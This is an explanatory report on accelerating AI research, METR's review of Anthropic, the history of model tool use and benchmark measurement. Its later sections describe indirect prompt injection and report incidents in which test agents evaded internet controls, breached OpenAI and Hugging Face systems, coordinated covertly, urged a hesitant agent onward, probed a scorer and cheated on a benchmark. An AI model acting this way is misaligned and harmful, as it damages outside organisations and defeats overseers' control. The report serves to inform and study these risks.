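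The loss fell slowly until February 2026, even though benchmark scores began rising faster in 2024. This is evidence that the acceleration came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning rather than a sudden improvement in pretraining.

The sharper fall after February 2026 means that the probability a model typically gave to the right token rose by 17% a year, up from 2% a year before. At the new rate, a step as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 takes about six months. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can't explain the change, because OpenAI measured the models before that stage of training.

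However, the series doesn't show what improved pretraining. More compute, better algorithms and help from AI would all lower the loss. So would OpenAI releasing two years of accumulated gains at once, as gw suggests. Changes in the training data can also affect the loss. A newer model may predict OpenAI's code better because it has seen more code in a similar style. A bend in the loss on several unrelated kinds of held-out text would be stronger evidence of a general improvement.

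Equal drops in loss also don't necessarily make a model more useful by equal amounts. Some of the code is arbitrary, such as the names programmers pick, so no model can bring the loss to zero. The series is a good check on whether pretraining sped up, but a poor measure of how much more work a model can do.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Most of the evidence that AI itself has raised the pace comes from one company, Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, describes an investigation that ran from 12 August to 29 October. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of the change came from AI, and whether a bottleneck would soon stop the speed-up.

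Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, historical data on algorithmic efficiency, figures on training compute and headcount, counts of code changes, and staff surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. The Associated Press reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models and tokens to run them.

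The main result uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the recent pace is 29 points a year, as dprkay estimated, the earlier pace was about 15.

The newest models strongly influence this figure. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic reported a speed-up of 1.7 times in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic trained three such models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. A few more months of data could easily change the estimate again.

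The estimated speed-up also depends on how one analyses the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times across different analyses, with the figure dropping to 1.4 times when one includes models from other companies. A confidence interval for a single analysis doesn't cover the uncertainty from these choices. Allowing for this, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

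METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes most of the current acceleration, tentatively about 80%, to Anthropic's use of AI in research, but thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff said AI has mainly helped by assisting researchers and has made few fully autonomous contributions so far.

For *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimated that Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. AI-led work can't explain a change in pace that began in October 2025, so AI assistance and other causes must account for the early part. Anthropic used its own models to make these estimates, which is a reason not to rely on the exact percentages.

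METR's team had thought a marked acceleration unlikely without a remarkable increase in some other input, because of diminishing returns and the dependence on compute. After seeing the internal evidence, most of the staff on the project concluded that the pace had roughly doubled, though some disagreement remained. Mowshowitz adds that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The conclusion is more credible because it went against what the team believed beforehand.

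### How much of the rise AI caused

The 80% refers to the increase in pace, so it doesn't mean that AI produced 80% of Anthropic's progress. If $a$ is the new pace relative to the old one and $s$ is AI's share of the increase, then

$$\text{pace without the added AI help} = 1 + (1-s)(a-1)$$

With METR's figures, causes other than AI raised the pace from 1 to $1 + 0.2\times0.9 = 1.18$. AI then raised it to 1.9, a speed-up of $1.9/1.18 = 1.61$ times. This result changes a good deal with the inputs.

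| Total speed-up | AI's share of the rise | Pace without the added AI help | Speed-up from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 50% | 1.20 | 1.17 |
| 1.4 | 80% | 1.08 | 1.30 |
| 1.9 | 50% | 1.45 | 1.31 |
| 1.9 | 80% | 1.18 | 1.61 |
| 2.8 | 50% | 1.90 | 1.47 |
| 2.8 | 80% | 1.36 | 2.06 |

The baseline includes some help from AI, because Anthropic's researchers used models before October 2025. The 1.18 is therefore the pace with AI's contribution held at its earlier level. Without any AI, the company would have been even slower.

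Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below 50%. His argument is about the compute researchers use to test ideas, which METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out as a cause. If AI lets researchers produce more ideas, Anthropic has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test them. He uses a formula from Greenblatt:

$$\text{software progress} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{research compute}^{0.45}$$

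If research compute stayed on its old path, AI would have to make labour 2.4 times as productive for progress to be 1.61 times as fast ($1.61^{1/0.55} = 2.4$). If Anthropic increased research compute in the same proportion as labour, a 1.61-fold increase in each would be enough. Labour would then account for 55% of that gain on a log scale, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

Whether to attribute the extra compute to AI depends on why one is asking. If Anthropic bought it because AI had made researchers more productive, AI is still the underlying cause. In that case, though, limiting research compute would still slow progress considerably, and Tadepalli concludes that his result supports such limits. Anthropic has started to publish how it allocates its compute, and more of those figures over time would show whether research compute grew faster.

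Anthropic has also provided some direct evidence on labour. It reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output, which is roughly in line with the 2.4 times above. The inference depends on each line of code being as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with his modelling.

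Suppose research output grows with the amount of code raised to the power 0.4. Eight times as much code then gives 2.3 times the output, but only 1.7 times if half the new lines are padding. Counting lines therefore leaves the size of the effect quite uncertain, even if nobody doubts its direction.

Staff surveys give much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive, The Indian Express reports. Under Greenblatt's formula, progress would then be $12^{0.55} = 3.9$ times as fast, above METR's upper figure of 3.

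METR treats these polls as very weak evidence, partly because staff put little effort into their answers and partly because individual gains don't add up to an equal gain for the company. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing. The surveys suggest that staff find AI very helpful, but they are of little use for judging whether the speed-up is 1.3x or 2x.

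### Catching up, spending and hidden evidence

Some of Anthropic's acceleration could come from catching up. A company that has fallen behind can improve quickly by adopting methods its rivals have already tried. Suppose the frontier rises steadily by 15 points a year. Over the 19 months from March 2024 to October 2025, one company falls five points behind, and it makes up the gap in the following year. Its pace rises from 11.8 to 20 points a year, making it about 1.7 times as fast, even though the frontier's pace hasn't changed.

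METR accepts that its estimate may overstate the acceleration if Anthropic's early growth was unusually slow. The 1.4-times result with other companies' models is consistent with this, as is Epoch's index, which shows no second acceleration among public models. But public scores leave out Anthropic's newest models, so a second acceleration is still possible. The safest reading is that Anthropic sped up more than the frontier as a whole.

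Money is another possible cause. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Revenue, which pays for compute and staff, grew faster over the same period. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts the combined revenue growth of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026.

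Even here, part of the acceleration may come from a change in each company's share of revenue. Todd notes that OpenAI's revenue had grown three to four times a year and Anthropic's about ten times. If OpenAI keeps growing 3.5 times a year and Anthropic 10 times, their combined revenue grows 4.2 times a year when Anthropic has a tenth of it and 6.8 times when Anthropic has half. Combined growth therefore speeds up as Anthropic's share rises, even if neither company's growth rate changes. Anyone measuring the pace of a whole industry should check for this effect before looking for a deeper cause.

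METR only partly answers the question about spending. It rules out faster growth in training compute, and it had Anthropic's headcount figures, but it says it may have underweighted causes other than AI. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how much of the rise came from hiring or from more experiments.

The choice of tasks could also bias the AECI, which consists of work that a program or a language model can grade. The index could overstate progress on other kinds of work, and METR limits its main conclusion to gradable tasks. But METR also saw signs that the index had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. OpenAI's pretraining scores suggest that recent progress isn't confined to gradable tasks, though those scores come from another company.

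The redactions are the most serious obstacle to resolving these disputes. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR concedes that the public must trust its judgement far more than is ideal. METR was free to state its main conclusions and disclose where they depend on redacted evidence, but researchers at both organisations are still unsure how to fit that evidence together.

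Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defends the decision in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says that publishing the causes would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is hard to tell exactly how much AI is speeding up the research.

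His reason is plausible, but it means the 80% depends on the judgement of a few people. METR did criticise its host where it disagreed. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration. METR also thought the company might already have crossed its early warning threshold, according to its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). These criticisms are some reassurance about METR's independence, but they don't replace the missing data.

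### Faster progress and a loop that sustains itself

If AI has already sped up AI research, better models should speed it up further. Whether this feedback loop can sustain itself depends on how much further improvement each improvement leads to. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) expresses this with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Multiplying the elasticities along the loop gives its overall strength, $r$.

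In the simplest case, a 1% gain in capability leads to a further gain of $r$%, then $r^2$%, and so on. If $r$ is below 1, the gains add up to

$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

A loop strength of 0.5 therefore doubles the effect of an outside improvement, and a strength of 0.8 multiplies it by five. At 1 or above, the sum has no limit, and progress can accelerate without further outside improvements. Cunningham and colleagues conclude from a rough calculation that the loop isn't yet strong enough for this but appears to be getting stronger.

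This is compatible with METR's result. In the same simple model, a speed-up of 1.61 times corresponds to $r = 0.38$, if we ignore delays and assume that the loop contributed nothing before. AI can therefore speed up progress considerably without starting a self-sustaining process.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, draws the same distinction and updates more on one half of it. He now strongly expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he had thought. He is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating, with compute held fixed, until it produced superintelligence. He reaches this view by dividing the loop into three links:

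- **From capability to research labour.** A moderate rise in capability recently produced a large increase in useful labour, so he thinks this link is much stronger than he used to.
- **From labour to total research effort.** Extra labour is less valuable if researchers must wait for compute to run their experiments. Davidson takes the twofold speed-up as evidence against severe bottlenecks of this kind, but thinks milder ones could still appear later.
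- **From research effort to capability.** Reinforcement learning made progress easier for a given amount of effort. This raises his estimate of the link a little.

Davidson points out that if AI added less labour than METR thinks, each unit of research effort must have produced more progress than expected. That would strengthen the last link in the argument, between research effort and progress, instead of the first, between AI and labour. So the argument still has some force for people who doubt that AI caused the recent acceleration.

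Tadepalli's argument is more damaging to the middle link. Davidson assumes that growth in labour sped up while growth in compute did not. If Anthropic also expanded its research compute faster than before, the doubling is much weaker evidence about whether extra labour is useful without extra compute. We need figures for research compute to settle this, and the answer affects what we should expect if the supply of chips stopped keeping up.

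Davidson also warns that full automation would probably make progress two to three times faster even if it didn't keep accelerating. So his distinction is little reassurance to anyone worried about having enough time to prepare.

The speed of the loop matters as well as its strength. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the delay before an improvement in capability raises research productivity. Suppose each round of improvement is 1.2 times as large as the last. If a round takes a year, improvements grow by 20% a year, but if a round takes three months, they roughly double in size each year ($1.2^4 = 2.07$). The model also allows each improvement to be harder to find than the last, which can weaken a strong loop until it no longer sustains itself.

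Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, finds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That conclusion depends mostly on whether the acceleration does compound. Over the next two years, a constant pace of 1.9 times the old rate would bring 3.8 years' worth of progress at the old rate, while a pace that started at 1.9 and doubled every year would bring 8.2. METR saw no major bottleneck that would prevent further progress within 12 months, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times and isn't confident in that finding.

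## How language models came to use tools and outside services

The coding agents that speed up work at Anthropic open files, run programs and read the results. A language model can't do this by itself because it only produces text. The software around the model, called the harness, treats certain passages of that text as requests to other programs and carries them out. Each request is a tool call, and a tool can be anything a program can reach, from a calculator to another company's payment system.

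### One question and two tool calls

Suppose someone asks an assistant what 240 software licences at $35 each cost in euros today. The model's training data can't contain today's exchange rate, and models sometimes slip in arithmetic. With a search tool and a calculator, the work goes as follows:

1. The harness puts the question into the model's context, the text the model takes into account when it writes. It adds a description of each tool, with its name, its purpose and the input it needs.
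2. The model writes a structured request, such as `{"tool": "search", "query": "euro dollar exchange rate today"}`, and stops.
3. The harness checks that the tool exists, that the input has the right form and that the user allows such requests. It then runs the search.
4. The harness adds the result to the context. Say that one euro costs $1.12.
5. The model continues from the longer context and asks the calculator for `240 * 35 / 1.12`.
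6. The harness runs the calculation and adds the result, 7,500.
7. The model writes that the licences cost 7,500 euros. This text contains no request, so the loop ends.

The harness ran the model three times to get one answer. Most harnesses also stop the loop at a limit on steps, time or cost.

The loop doesn't force the model to use a tool. The model could have answered at once with an exchange rate from its training data and worded the answer just as confidently. The check in step 3 also can't detect whether a request makes sense. If the model had multiplied by 1.12 instead of dividing, the calculator would have correctly returned 9,408, but the conversion would have been wrong.

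### From a text browser to function calling

In an early example of tool use, OpenAI's *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only browser in which it could search, follow links, scroll and quote passages. GPT-3 could already read and summarise, but it didn't know the browser's commands, so the researchers trained it on about 6,000 recordings of people answering questions with the same browser. They also collected about 21,500 comparisons of answers, mostly to train a second model to predict which answers people prefer. The answers quoted their sources so that readers could check them. People preferred the best version's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

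A year later, a team from Princeton and Google showed that a large model could use tools without any such training. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, put between one and six worked examples into the prompt of PaLM-540B, a Google model, and left the model itself unchanged. Each example alternated between thoughts, actions and observations. A thought has no effect on the outside world, but it becomes part of the context $c$ and so influences the next action:

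$$c_{t+1} = (c_t,\ \text{thought}) \qquad\text{or}\qquad c_{t+1} = (c_t,\ \text{action},\ \text{observation})$$

The researchers tested ReAct on questions whose answers require several Wikipedia articles, then sorted a sample of failures by hand. Invented facts caused 56% of the failures when the model reasoned without tools and none when it used ReAct. But reasoning errors rose from 16% of failures to 47%, partly because the model sometimes repeated the same steps, and another 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful. On these questions, ReAct was slightly less accurate than reasoning alone. Combining the two worked best, for example by having the model fall back on its own knowledge when searching failed.

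Prompting also turned out to be fragile. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's gains on tasks such as a text-based household game to the close resemblance between the examples and the task, and finds that changes as small as substituting a synonym in an example can affect performance. This is a good reason to doubt that the written thoughts caused the gains, but it isn't evidence against the loop itself. Yao and colleagues had already found a more robust approach. With prompting alone, ReAct was the worst of four methods on smaller versions of PaLM. After training on 3,000 successful runs, it was the best, and the smallest model then beat every prompted version of a model almost eight times its size.

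Human demonstrations are expensive, so Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, had a model make its own training examples. The model inserted possible tool calls into ordinary web text, and the researchers ran the calls. They kept a call only if it helped the model predict the words that followed:

$$L^- - L^+ \ge \tau$$

$L^+$ is the loss on the following text when the model sees the call and its result. $L^-$ is the loss without the call, or with the call but no result, whichever is lower. With natural logarithms and a threshold $\tau$ of 1, a call is kept only if its result makes the next few tokens at least about 2.7 times as probable on a weighted average. For example, a calculator result of 0.29 helps the model predict the percentage in a sentence saying that 400 of 1,400 participants, or 29%, passed a test. The researchers then trained the model on the calls they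 had kept, so it learned which tool to use and when. In their tests they allowed only one call per input, but the question about licences needs two.

Commercial products followed in the same year. OpenAI introduced plugins in March 2023, and its *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) describes them as tools for getting current information, running computations and using other companies' services. OpenAI restricted its own browsing plugin, which could fetch pages but not submit forms or make transactions, according to *New ChatGPT Plugins Link Present-Day Internet and Third-Party Apps to Generative AI* (2023). Plugins from other companies could do more, and SiliconANGLE (2023) gives the example of a retailer whose plugin places orders for customers.

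In June, OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) offered the same ability to developers. An API is an interface through which one program calls another. A developer could send descriptions of functions along with a prompt, and the model would return a structured request for the developer's own code to run. In *OpenAI*, a note on his blog the same day, the programmer Simon Willison called this "effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern". But OpenAI had trained its models to produce the requests, so developers no longer had to prompt them with examples.

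For ordinary developers, tool use moved from prompting into training in 2023, although WebGPT had shown two years earlier that such training worked. By 2026, models were learning much more in training than how to format a request. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that for some training tasks, isolated virtual computers called sandboxes carry out the model's actions, and that in some cases the model can delegate work to other agents. A newer model may therefore use tools better partly because it practised with similar ones.

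### Screens, a common standard and other agents

Function calling works only with services that offer an API, and much of the software people use at work doesn't have one. In October 2024, Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) announced a way for a model to use such software. *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability* (Willison, 2024) explains that the developer supplies the computer and sends the model screenshots, and the model replies with mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Can Control Your Computer* (Jackson, 2024) quotes Anthropic's aim of teaching "general computer skills" instead of building a tool for each task. The model was still bad at using computers at launch. PPC Land reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.9% on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, using only screenshots.

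Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, published a month later, described another obstacle, which was that every new data source needed its own custom connection. If ten assistants each need a separate connection to fifty services, developers have to write and maintain 500 connections. With a common standard, each assistant and each service needs only one, for a total of 60.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is such a standard. To connect a service, its operator or anyone else can write a small program called a server. The server lists tools, resources that may be worth adding to the context, and ready-made prompts (Willison, 2024, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*). The assistant's software reads the list and sends requests in a fixed format. The tool descriptions in step 1 of the loop can therefore come from someone the assistant's developer doesn't know. Wikipedia's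 *Model Context Protocol* cites TechCrunch reports that OpenAI adopted the standard in March 2025 and that Google announced its support in April.

During 2025 and 2026, developers let agents run for hours and began to use them as tools for other agents. The delegating agent sends a description of the task in an ordinary tool call and receives a report as the result. Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) says that agents in August 2026 used websites where they were signed in, responded to events and remembered earlier work. By then, Anthropic had also proposed a standard for agents that operate physical equipment.

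Long runs depend heavily on recovering from mistakes. If each step goes right 99% of the time and one mistake ruins the result, a run of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time ($0.99^{100}$). An agent that notices and repairs half its mistakes succeeds 61% of the time. The repetitive loops that Yao and colleagues saw in 2022 would make a run of several hours useless, so better tools alone couldn't have produced today's agents.

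### What tools supply

Tools make up for four separate limits of a bare language model, and none of them removes its limit completely.

| Tools supply | Limit of the bare model | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh information | Its knowledge ends with its training data | The search misses the answer or finds an unreliable page |
| Exact computation | It makes slips in arithmetic and long calculations | The model sets up the wrong calculation |
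| Memory beyond the context window | It can take in only so much text at once | The model saves the wrong notes or fails to find the right ones |
| Power to act | It can only produce text | The action is mistaken, unauthorised or irreversible |

WebGPT shows why access to current sources doesn't guarantee a true answer. When Nakano and colleagues asked whether a wish comes true if you dream about it, the model replied that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought". It sometimes quoted highly unreliable pages, and its citations made the answers look more authoritative. The researchers worried that users would rely on its answers too much.

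The context window is the most text a model can take in at once. Developers have enlarged it many times, and the version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI released with function calling held 16,000 tokens, four times as many as before. Yet a long project still produces more text than fits. This problem was extreme for WebGPT, which began every step with a fresh context and a written summary of its progress, and lost anything the summary left out. Agents that keep notes in files can store far more, but a mistaken note can mislead them for the rest of the project.

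Letting a model act on outside systems carries a different kind of risk from letting it search or calculate, because a payment or a file deletion takes effect before anyone reads the answer. A bad search or calculation usually leads only to a wrong answer, which the user may still catch. Read-only tools such as OpenAI's browsing plugin can still reveal private information, though, because even a search sends text to somebody else's computer.

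### When nobody knows the whole system

WebGPT defined all ten commands its model could use in the browser, so its researchers knew everything the model could do there. A company that offers a model through an API doesn't know this, because it tests the model with some tools, customers connect others, and the owners of those services may change them later without telling anyone. Fifty services can form 1,225 pairs, and some pairs are risky even when each service is fairly harmless by itself. For example, an agent that can both read email and make payments could make a payment because of a stranger's message, which it couldn't do with either tool alone.

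Text in a web page or an email can work as a command because the harness puts tool results into the same context as the user's instructions. Developers train models to give the user's instructions priority, but both are tokens in one sequence, with no firm barrier between them. An attacker can exploit this by planting instructions where an agent is likely to read them, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection.

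When OpenAI introduced function calling, it warned that instructions in untrusted data from a tool can lead a model to take unintended actions. In the announcement, which Tencent Cloud carries in Chinese, OpenAI advised developers to use information only from trusted tools and to ask the user for confirmation before an action with real consequences, such as sending an email or buying something.

The advice is sound but works poorly for long-running agents. A trustworthy search engine can still return a malicious page, so an agent limited to trusted information could not use most of the web. Asking for confirmation works for a single purchase, but someone who has to approve dozens of actions a day may stop reading the requests.

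Attackers seem to be taking more interest. *awesome ai agent attacks*, an online list of incidents, cites a Google finding that the number of web pages with malicious instructions of this kind rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The figure doesn't measure how often these attempts succeed.

### Agents that reached real systems

In 2021, Nakano and colleagues suggested that a model able to fill in web forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer, and that reinforcement learning would then probably encourage this. They judged the risk from WebGPT itself to be very low, but wanted developers of more capable models to meet a higher burden of proof before allowing web access, even during training. In 2026, agents being tested at several companies reached real outside systems without authorisation.

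The largest known case began in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests. In July, models running with reduced safeguards got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to work separately but found a way to exchange messages through a shared service. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents were involved. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

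Unsolvable tasks played a large part. Of the 898 tasks in the test, OpenAI found 198 that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those the agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky approaches the longer they worked.

The two accounts differ somewhat on what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI calls their attempts to look up solutions online a primary driver of the incident. METR thinks the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the automated scorer worked. METR's explanation fits better with OpenAI's finding that most agents already had the correct answers. They kept going because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained those answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the attack couldn't have improved the agents' results.

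Messages from other agents had a similar effect to hostile text in a tool's output. OpenAI reports that agents didn't always distrust goals passed on by other agents. In one case, an agent paused because the next step seemed unauthorised, and another agent told it to continue and gave it a six-minute deadline. No outsider had planted these messages, so screening for human attackers wouldn't have been enough.

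METR's figures are approximate. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and focused on the week of 7 to 13 July. They had to leave much of the analysis of about 1,300 very long transcripts to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although METR states that nothing important is missing beyond the omissions noted in the report.

OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). By OpenAI's account, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who dealt with a related outage in July didn't realise how significant this was. A security alert led to an investigation on 19 July, eight days after the agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers.

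OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its models could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model gained unauthorised access to the systems of a real organisation. Three organisations were affected, and the two that Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed. In one incident, harmful software that a model had put online ran on 15 real systems.

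Anthropic's models could reach the internet without breaking out of their test environment, because a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor the outside company that ran the tests with it knew this. The models had been told in their prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, and they mostly treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. Anthropic therefore regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what people intend.

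That description is fair for how the incidents began, but less so for how they continued. In all four runs that affected one organisation, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the target was real and still didn't stop. Claude Mythos 5 correctly suspected that it was on the real internet, then reasoned itself back into believing that everything was simulated. Only a newer research model stopped after concluding that its target was real. Anthropic finds this encouraging but cautions that three separate incidents aren't a controlled comparison.

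OpenAI and Anthropic are probably not the only companies whose agents have misbehaved. The Decoder reports that METR's Frontier Risk Report documented dozens more incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies. Companies that haven't searched their records as thoroughly as Anthropic may not know what their agents have accessed.

The incidents also make capabilities harder to measure. A test score normally describes one agent with a known set of tools. At OpenAI, agents shared discoveries and computing power across runs that should have been independent, and METR found that they reached milestones none of them could have reached alone.

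## Measuring what tools add to a model

A model's test score also depends on its tools, harness and budget. To measure what one of these adds, a tester has to change only that one and keep everything else fixed, including the model's weights (the numbers set in training).

### Changing one setting at a time

The tester needs one saved version of the model, one list of tasks, and one grader. After a baseline run, the tester changes a single setting, repeats the tasks, and records the cost of both runs beside the scores. The settings that matter most are the tools, the harness, the number of attempts at each task, and the token or time budget.

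A difference in token budget alone can change which of two models scores higher. In ProgramBench, a model gets a compiled program with its documentation and has to write source code that behaves the same way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a version in which each model works through five episodes, with up to a million fresh tokens in each. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 80% of the hidden tests after one episode and 90% after five. Opus 5 passed 83% and 93%. The older model would therefore look better if it were given five episodes and Opus 5 only one.

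For repeated attempts, it is tempting to calculate the result instead of measuring it. If attempts were independent, a model with success rate $p$ would succeed at least once in $k$ attempts with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 77.8% of its attempts at Toolathlon, a set of office and web tasks, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. If every attempt at every task had the same independent chance of success, three attempts per task would solve 98.9% of the tasks, but they solved only 81.5%. The model solved 73.1% of the tasks in all three attempts and 18.5% in none, so extra attempts could help with only the remaining 8.4%.

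Evaluations should report cost alongside the score because small gains can be expensive. Suppose a model solves 60% of tasks with one harness at $1 per task, and 64% with another at $4 per task. On 100 tasks, the second harness costs $300 more for four more solved tasks, or $75 per additional task solved.

### Scores from different companies

Companies rarely use the same settings, so scores from different companies' harnesses are hard to compare. Databricks, which created the document benchmark OfficeQA Pro, gave Claude Fable 5 the documents as images and measured 57.9%. Anthropic supplied extracted text and measured 67.1% for Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights. Most of the nine-point difference probably comes from the document format.

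Failed runs and safeguards also affect scores. On Toolathlon, Anthropic measured 79.9% for Opus 4.8, while the public leaderboard shows 76.2%. The leaderboard's harness produced nothing in 11 of 324 runs and counted them as the model's failures. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line work, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, although they differ only in their safeguards. When Fable's safeguards block a request, an older Claude model may finish the task, so Fable's score can include the older model's work.

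Running both models in the same harness removes some of these differences. In results from the evaluator Harbor, Opus 5 led OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by 43.3% to 34.4% on FrontierBench, with Sol running in OpenAI's own Codex harness. Anthropic then ran both models in mini-SWE-agent, a simple public harness. Opus 5 scored 44.4% and Sol 37.5%, which reduced the lead from 8.9 points to 6.9. With only 74 tasks, that change could be noise, but the second comparison is still fairer. Even a shared harness can suit one company's models better than another's, so it would be best to test both models in several.

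### Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a benchmark of 2,500 questions in dozens of subjects, written to be hard for specialists and difficult to answer with a quick search. Anthropic tests each of its models on HLE twice, once with reasoning alone and once with web search, page fetching and code execution. R&D World (2026) collected such pairs of scores from Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents for four of the models below. DeepSeek reported the pair for its own model, as cited in LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*, but doesn't describe the tools. The last two pairs come from Anthropic's July and September system cards.

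| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 | 0.33 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 0.33 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.3% | 64.7% | 8.4 | 0.35 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 | 0.18 |

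Newer models don't gain more from tools on this benchmark. The gain fell from 7.9 points for Mythos Preview to 5.5 for Mythos 5 and 4.1 for Fable 5.1, and it barely changed from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. The best Claude models all score near 65% with tools, even though their scores without tools are up to 4.6 points apart. Better models may now know or work out what older ones had to look up. Alternatively, many of the remaining questions may have wrong reference answers or be impossible to answer by searching, in which case no tool would help.

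Differences of a point or two in the gain mean little. Anthropic has published three pairs of scores, with and without tools, for the weights that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share, and the gain from tools was 5.5 points in June, 7.4 in July and 6.0 in September. The token limit has also changed. The notes *Humanity's Last Exam* by hugobowne record that Mythos Preview could use up to three million tokens with tools, whereas Anthropic's July and September tests stopped at one million.

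A list of tools can suggest that a model has far less power than it does. Before the September tests, Anthropic found that a model with an ordinary page-fetching tool could run its own code on public web services, outside the test environment, and send any request from there. Anthropic replaced the tool with one that opens only addresses already in the conversation.

Web access also lets a model look up the answers to HLE. Anthropic blocks sites known to discuss HLE and has another model review the transcripts for cheating. When better detection flagged three more cases for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) lowered that model's score with tools from 53.1% to 53.0%. Known cheating thus barely affects the score, though undetected cheating could also be inflating it.

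On other benchmarks, tools can add nothing or double the score. Anthropic gave three models a computer with standard software and a tool for cropping images.

| Benchmark | Opus 5 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chartography: reading specialised charts | 29.6% to 83.0% | 36.6% to 84.2% | 42.6% to 86.2% |
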